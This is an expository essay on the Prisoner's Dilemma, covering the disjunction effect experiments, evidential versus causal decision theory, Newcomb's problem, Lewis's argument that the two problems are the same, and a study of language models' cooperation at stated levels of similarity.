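Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, had students play a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas and told them that they faced a different student each time. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, participants learned that they had been randomly selected for a bonus group that would sometimes get information about the other player's choice. They played each game in three versions, one in which they knew the other player had defected, one in which they knew the other had cooperated, and one in which they did not know the other's choice.

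In one of the games, T, R, P and S were 85, 75, 30 and 25, so the dilemma was mild, with K = 0.75. Across the games, participants cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they did not know what the other had done.

If everyone had followed the sure-thing principle, anyone who cooperated without knowing the other player's move would also have cooperated in at least one of the two versions where the move was known. Such cooperation could account for at most 3 + 16 = 19 per cent of cases. In at least 18 per cent of cases, therefore, a participant cooperated when the move was unknown but defected both when they knew the other player had defected and when they knew the other player had cooperated.

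Altruism or a dislike of inequality cannot explain this pattern by itself. Someone who defects whichever choice they know the other player made prefers T to R and P to S, all things considered, and so should also defect when the other player's choice is unknown. The participants' preferences would have to depend on what they knew when they chose, and a ranking of the four outcomes does not include that.

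### Why people might do this

Shafir and Tversky's main explanation is that people who are uncertain do not think through each possibility. A participant who knows that the other player has cooperated can defect to get the highest payoff, and one who knows that the other player has defected can defect to avoid the lowest payoff or to punish them. Neither reason clearly applies when the participant does not know what the other player chose.

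They found a similar pattern, which they called the disjunction effect, with a gamble that offered equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. In the experiment, as Nasu and Maruyama (2026) describe it in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, participants imagined having played the gamble once and decided whether to play again. Most accepted if they had won, and most accepted if they had lost, but most declined if they did not know the result. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992) reports that people follow the sure-thing principle once they know what they would prefer in each case, which suggests that they misapply the principle rather than reject it.

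*Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hristova and Grinberg, 2010) discusses two more of Shafir and Tversky's suggestions. One is that knowing the other player's move reduces the matrix to a single column, in which only the player's own choice matters. A player who doesn't know the other's move has to look at the whole matrix, and can see that mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. The other suggestion is "quasi-magical thinking", in which people know that their choice can't influence the other player's but act as if it could, and so act as if the second premise were false.

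### Later experiments

Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked participants to guess the other player's choice instead of telling them what it was. The disjunction effect appeared again, and it also appeared in an asymmetric version of the game and in a game that was not a dilemma. This last result is evidence against explanations that depend on the appeal of mutual cooperation.

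Hristova and Grinberg tested whether the difficulty of the game was responsible. Thirty-three people played against a computer, with K at about 0.7 in every game. Some games had round payoffs, such as 90, 80, 30 and 20, and others had similar but less round ones, such as 91, 83, 34 and 22. In a second experiment, 27 people played the same games after learning that the computer had chosen all its moves before the session began, which was meant to discourage quasi-magical thinking.

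Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, had 72 students play 150 rounds each, supposedly against a new opponent every time. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists results from an experiment with seven different games. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative:

| Experiment | Other defected | Other cooperated | Not known |
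|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 |
| Seven games in *Brainwave Phase Stability*, average | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 12 | 11 | 27 |
| The same, round payoffs | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Moves fixed beforehand, awkward payoffs | 7 | 12 | 21 |
| Moves fixed beforehand, round payoffs | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Xin and colleagues | 20 | 30 | 36 |

In every row but one, players cooperated most often when they didn't know the other player's move, but the difference was always smaller after 1992. In the experiment with seven games, the difference appeared in only four.

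Hristova and Grinberg conclude that complexity is a major cause. In their first experiment, with awkward payoffs, people cooperated significantly more when they didn't know the other player's move than when they knew it was to cooperate or knew it was to defect. With round payoffs, or with moves fixed beforehand, cooperation was no longer significantly higher when the move was unknown than when it was known to be cooperation. But each experiment had only about 30 people, so a real difference could easily go undetected. With awkward payoffs, the difference was still 9 percentage points after participants learned that the moves were fixed.

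Xin and colleagues measured how much each student valued other people's payoffs. They then compared how often the student cooperated when the other player's move was unknown with the average of the rates when the other was known to have cooperated and known to have defected. The difference was about 4 percentage points for the most selfish students, 12 for the most altruistic and 12.5 for those in between. The estimates for the two extreme groups are rough because each had only 12 students. Response times suggested that knowing the other had defected made students more inclined to defect before they began to deliberate, and that knowing the other had cooperated had no such effect.

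### Mixing up the columns

Nobandegani and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, attribute the effect to a shortcut in reasoning. In their model, the player treats cooperating and defecting as two separate gambles, imagines one result of each, and picks the choice with the better result. The two results can come from different columns of the matrix, and a player who compares R with P will cooperate. The other possible comparisons, R with T, S with P and S with T, all favour defecting. A player who knows the other's move has only one column to consider and cannot make the mistake of comparing results across columns.

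In the model, players are more likely to imagine a comparison if the difference between the payoffs is large. If the likelihood is simply proportional to the difference, which is close to what the model assumes, the chance of cooperating is

(R − P) / [(R − P) + (T − R) + (P − S) + (T − S)]

This simplifies to (R − P)/(2(T − S)), or K/2. For the game with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, the formula gives 37.5 per cent, almost exactly the overall cooperation rate that Shafir and Tversky observed. But it fits the 2026 experiment badly. K was about 0.25, which implies a cooperation rate of about 13 per cent, and the students cooperated 36 per cent of the time.

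Other researchers have argued that the results violate the law of total probability, by which the rate when the other player's move is unknown should lie between the two rates when it is known, and have turned to the mathematics of quantum theory instead. Nasu and Maruyama reply that this argument assumes each participant is privately certain of what the other will do. If some are unsure, they form a third group, which could cooperate more often than either of the certain groups. Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model with such a group can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 100 per cent.

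This makes the results consistent with probability theory but not with the sure-thing principle, since people who would defect if they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, cooperate when they don't know it. Because the model can fit any three rates, testing it would require separate information about what each participant expected.

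## When the players' choices are correlated

Suppose Thelma plays the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) against an exact replica of herself, with the same memories, information and habits of thought. She can be practically certain that the replica will choose as she does. That leaves mutual cooperation, which gives her 3, and mutual defection, which gives her 1, so it seems that she should cooperate.

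The usual reply is that Thelma's choice doesn't affect the replica's, so the dominance argument still holds. She does better by defecting whatever the replica does, however sure she is that the two will choose alike. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), many decision theorists accept this reply, including Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce.

The paper argues against defection. It points out that someone who programs an agent to play against a perfect copy of itself should not make it defect. Defenders of defection can agree, because the program affects what both copies do. They disagree with the paper about what the agent should do once it is playing.

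Leslie (1991) argues that a player who makes a choice is "quasi-causing" an exact double to make the same one. This isn't true causation, but Leslie considers it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. In Leslie's example, the two halves of a universe match exactly, so a person who wants a bird killed in the other half needs only to throw a stone in this one.

### Evidential and causal expected utility

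The two sides also disagree about how to calculate an expected payoff. Evidential decision theory weights each payoff by the probability of the other player's choice, given the player's own choice. Let m be the probability that the other cooperates if the player cooperates, and n the probability that the other defects if the player defects. The evidential expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: mR + (1 − m)S
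- defect: nP + (1 − n)T

If m and n are both 0.9 in the running example, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

Causal decision theory asks what each act would bring about. Since neither player can influence the other, the probability that the other cooperates, q, has to be the same in both calculations:

- cooperate: qR + (1 − q)S
- defect: qT + (1 − q)P

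Defecting is then better whatever q is, because D is dominant.

A causal decision theorist can still use the correlation to estimate q. If Thelma thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that the other player will match her with probability 0.9, then q is 0.5, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3. On this theory, she may not raise q when she considers cooperating and lower it when she considers defecting.

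### How likely a match has to be

Suppose that the other player matches Thelma's choice with the same probability p whichever choice she makes, so that m = n = p. Cooperation has the higher evidential expected payoff if

pR + (1 − p)S > pP + (1 − p)T

Collecting the terms in p and in 1 − p gives p(R − P) > (1 − p)(T − S), and therefore

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

Dividing the top and bottom by T − S turns the right-hand side into 1/(1 + K), where K is Rapoport's index. In the running example the threshold is 5/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 0.71. The milder the dilemma, the less reliable the match has to be:

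| T, R, P, S | K | Probability of a match needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000, 0 | 0.998 | 0.5005 |
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 10, 1, −1, −10 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* suggests that cooperating seems prudent when the opponent is guaranteed to match one's choice 90 per cent of the time. If one accepts the evidential calculation, that is right for the first three games in the table. In Nash's game, the last in the table, cooperating with such an opponent has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, and defecting has one of −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.1, so even an evidential decision theorist should defect.

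Because T > R > P > S, defection has the higher causal expectation for every q. K is always between 0 and 1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the threshold is always between 1/2 and 1. Cooperation therefore has the higher evidential expectation if a match is certain, and defection has it if p is 1/2 or less. For any p in between, the answer depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their ranking.

If m and n differ, the condition for cooperating becomes

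m(R − S) + n(T − P) > T − S

which in the running example is 3m + 4n > 5. The average of m and n is then not enough to decide. With m = 0.9 and n = 0.5, the left-hand side is 4.7 and defection is better. With m = 0.5 and n = 0.9, it is 5.1 and cooperation is better, although the average is 0.7 both times.

### Newcomb's problem

The first row of the table comes from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969. A player sees a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque box containing either a million dollars or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise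 left it empty.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **Take both boxes** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes is dominant because it always adds 1,000. But people who take one box usually leave with a million, while those who take both usually leave with 1,000. Nozick favoured taking both, but remarked that people divide almost evenly and that many think the other half is just being silly. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 per cent chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

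According to Scientific American (1974), many readers who wrote in about the problem objected that the dominance argument wrongly assumes that the contents of the box are probabilistically independent of the player's choice. A two-boxer can answer that causal independence is enough. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives a different argument against this answer. People who expect to take both boxes also expect to get only 1,000. The only aim they can offer to justify their choice is to get more than they would by taking one box, and the paper argues that this aim is not intelligible. Two-boxers, however, think the whole point of making a choice is to compare what one gets with what one would otherwise get.

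### Lewis's argument that the problems are the same

Steven Brams showed in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* that the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma are a symmetrical version of those of Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979) later went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and claimed that the two problems are "one and the same problem".

Lewis replaces the prison sentences with money. Each prisoner may take 1,000 dollars or leave it. A prisoner who leaves it gets nothing for doing so, but the partner receives a million. (This is a donation game with a cost of 1,000 and a benefit of a million, plus a constant.) Each prisoner's situation then has three features:

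1. I am offered 1,000.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if my partner does not take the 1,000.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two features. In place of the third, I get the million if and only if someone predicts that I will not take my 1,000. Lewis argues that this difference disappears once we remove what is inessential:

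- The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it.
- Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result could support one.
- One such process is to put a replica of me in the same situation and see what the replica does.
- A replica need not be perfect, and the most readily available kind is another person facing the same choice, such as my fellow prisoner.

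Even a poor replica can favour one-boxing, because the million is worth so much more than the thousand. Lewis calculates that one-boxing has the higher evidential expectation if the predictor's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, this threshold is 0.5005, the same as the one derived above. Lewis can use an average because Newcomb's payoffs have equal gains from switching. R − S therefore equals T − P, so m and n carry equal weight, which they do not in the running example.

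On Lewis's view, anyone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, and anyone who would take both boxes should defect. Lewis would take both and defect, however alike the partners are. If the two problems are the same, as Lewis argues, then Newcomb's problem can't be dismissed as too strange to learn from, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are, in Lewis's words, "deplorably common in real life".

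Real dilemmas rarely have a threshold as low as Lewis's. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, gives a version with only 1,100 dollars in the opaque box and 1,000 in the transparent one, which raises the threshold to 0.9545. Below the threshold, evidential and causal decision theory both recommend defecting. Lewis accepts this and says such a case might still be called a version of Newcomb's problem. But the two theories conflict in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the players' similarity exceeds the threshold set by their payoffs.

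### Objections to the identity

Howard Sobel objected that two players can be almost certain to choose alike without either choice being evidence about the other. Suppose that Thelma is 99 per cent sure that she will cooperate and, on separate grounds, 99 per cent sure that Louise will. The probability that they match is 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98 per cent. But Louise is 99 per cent likely to cooperate whichever choice Thelma makes, so m is 0.99 and n is only 0.01. The evidential calculation depends on these probabilities of a match given each choice, not on the overall probability. In the running example, 3m + 4n is 3.01, well short of 5, so the calculation favours defecting.

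Badici accepts Sobel's point but denies that it refutes Lewis, who meant that the players reason alike, not just that they are likely to act alike. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel (1991) adds that, conversely, only some versions of Newcomb's problem are Prisoner's Dilemmas between the player and the predictor.

José Luis Bermúdez rejects the identity. In 2013 he argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if the players are highly confident that they are alike. Players that confident, he argued, cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and so do not believe they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis needs no such confidence, because 0.5005 is enough. Bermúdez's objection is weak even where the threshold is high, because in Nash's game the threshold still allows up to a 9 per cent chance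 of a mismatch, which a player with −10 at stake has good reason to take seriously.

Bermúdez later argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a strategic problem between players with preferences, while Newcomb's predictor neither chooses nor has preferences among the outcomes. Badici replies that a predictor can do otherwise and presumably prefers true predictions to false ones. A simpler answer is that Lewis compares one prisoner's decision with one box-chooser's, which is why he speaks of two Newcomb problems "side by side", one for each prisoner. Céspedes's *There are replicas and replicas* (2013) also defends Lewis against Bermúdez.

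The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Susan Hurley as another critic of the identity. Hurley thinks people are drawn to cooperate because two prisoners together can bring about an outcome that both prefer, rather than because of evidence about the partner. This is close to team reasoning. A box-chooser and a predictor have no such shared project, although people may be drawn to one box because they mistakenly assume something like it. If Hurley is right, someone could consistently cooperate with a partner and take both boxes, but only by giving a reason for cooperating that Lewis's three features leave out.

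### Are rational players replicas of each other?

Lawrence Davis argued in 1977 that players need not be twins for the replica argument to work. If both are rational, both know it, and the game is symmetric, then whatever reason recommends to one it also recommends to the other. They will therefore choose alike, and since R is greater than P, each should cooperate. (Lewis observes that players might also be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality.)

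The symmetry implies that two perfectly rational players will both cooperate or both defect, but not which. If defecting is rational, both will defect, and a player who cooperates instead is not acting rationally and so no longer has grounds to expect the other to do the same. Both would be better off if cooperating were rational, but that is not evidence that it is.

Ken Binmore objects that this kind of argument confuses two situations. If the players are bound to choose alike, there is only one decision to make, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they choose independently, one can defect while the other cooperates. And since Binmore takes payoffs to describe how a player would choose, any player whom Davis convinces that the other will cooperate will defect.

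In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno asks what someone has to assume to call a cooperator irrational. Bonanno defines a choice as rational if it is optimal given the player's preferences and beliefs. For a player who believes "If I play C, the other will play C, and if I play D, the other will play D," cooperating is optimal, so a critic has to find fault with those beliefs.

A standard model of a game specifies what each player does and believes, but not what a player believes would happen after a different choice. To judge whether a choice is rational, game theorists usually fill this gap, without saying so, by varying the player's strategy while holding fixed the player's beliefs about the other. This assumption rules out in advance the cooperator's belief that the other player's choice would probably change with their own. Bonanno traces the assumption through several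 formal definitions of rationality and shows that, without it, a player can count as rational and cooperate.

The restriction applies to what players believe, which may differ from the facts. Bonanno imagines a player whose opponent is a computer programmed to copy the player's choice. Cooperating would get the player a better result, but defecting is rational if the player believes that the computer will defect whatever the player does.

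Bonanno thinks it is not necessarily irrational to drop the restriction, since choices can be correlated through a common cause without either affecting the other. In Robert Aumann's example, a third player knows that two others went to the same business school. Without knowing what the school teaches, the third player can reasonably expect them to act alike. Wolfgang Spohn has developed a kind of equilibrium that allows a player's own choice to be correlated with the other's in this way, and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example.

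The business-school example shows that it is reasonable to believe in such correlations, which causal decision theorists don't dispute, but it doesn't show that a player should act on one. The third player only has to predict what two other people will do, whereas the cooperator uses the correlation to choose between acts. A player can accept "if I cooperate, the other will too" as a prediction but deny that the other *would* switch to defecting if they defected themselves. Bonanno sides with Keith DeRose, who holds that people deciding what to do properly use predictive conditionals, such as "if I leave at four, I won't be stuck in traffic". Causal decision theorists hold that the decision should depend on the other kind of conditional, about what would happen.

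### Similarity as a prediction of behaviour

Ilan Fischer of the University of Haifa uses the threshold 1/(1 + K) to predict what people do. According to Fischer's theory of "subjective expected relative similarity", people estimate how likely the other player is to make the same choice as they do, and cooperate if the estimate exceeds the game's threshold. In one experiment, 215 undergraduates played Prisoner's Dilemmas with thresholds of 0.63 or 0.8, after the researchers had led them to see the other player as more or less similar to themselves. The table gives the percentage who cooperated:

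| | Threshold 0.63 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Low similarity** | 33 | 25 |
| **High similarity** | 59 | 34 |

In a later study, Fischer and a colleague let 504 students form their own impressions of a partner. Pairs sat side by side, separated by a small curtain, and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or a tossed coin. They could see each other's answers for only six of the sequences. Each student then went to a separate cubicle and played a single game with the same partner. After choosing, but before learning the result, the students rated how closely their partner's thinking resembled their own.

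In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 73.6 per cent cooperated when the threshold was 0.61 and 43.5 per cent when it was 0.83. Cooperation was 64.5 per cent among students who rated the similarity in the upper half of the scale and 46.8 per cent among the rest. The formula for the threshold is the same in Chicken but can give values below 1/2. Cooperation in Chicken also fell as the threshold rose, from 95.2 per cent at 0.35 to 62.7 per cent at 0.61 and 54.7 per cent at about 0.83.

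The effect of the threshold is weak evidence for the theory, because any theory that says people cooperate more in milder dilemmas predicts it. The effect of similarity is more specific to the theory, but in the later study students may have rated their partners as more similar because they had just cooperated with them. The earlier experiment avoids this problem, but people in it may have cooperated because they liked or trusted a similar partner more, without estimating the chance of a match.

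One result of the later study is hard to reconcile with the theory. The threshold in a Prisoner's Dilemma is never below 1/2. If the ratings measured the perceived probability of a match, every student who marked the lower half of the scale should have defected, yet nearly half of them cooperated. The scale asked about ways of thinking, so it may not measure probability, but in that case the study cannot test whether people switch at the threshold.

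Experiments with actual twins have a similar limitation. Twins cooperate more than strangers do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that nobody seems to suggest they do so because of the replica argument.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models more directly in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They gave each model a figure for its similarity to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten choices at each level. Six of the models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and it gave the causal reply in some of its written reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and stopped cooperating at higher levels.

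The models' written reasoning also exposed an ambiguity in the idea of a match. Some treated a similarity of p as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but most of these assumed that an opponent who was not matching them would simply defect, rather than do the opposite. A defector then always meets a defector, so n is 1, and cooperating has the higher evidential expectation if pR + (1 − p)S > P, or

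p > (P − S)/(R − S)

In the running example, this threshold is 1/3 instead of 5/7. Two players who both accept the evidential calculation and both estimate the similarity at 50 per cent could therefore choose differently.
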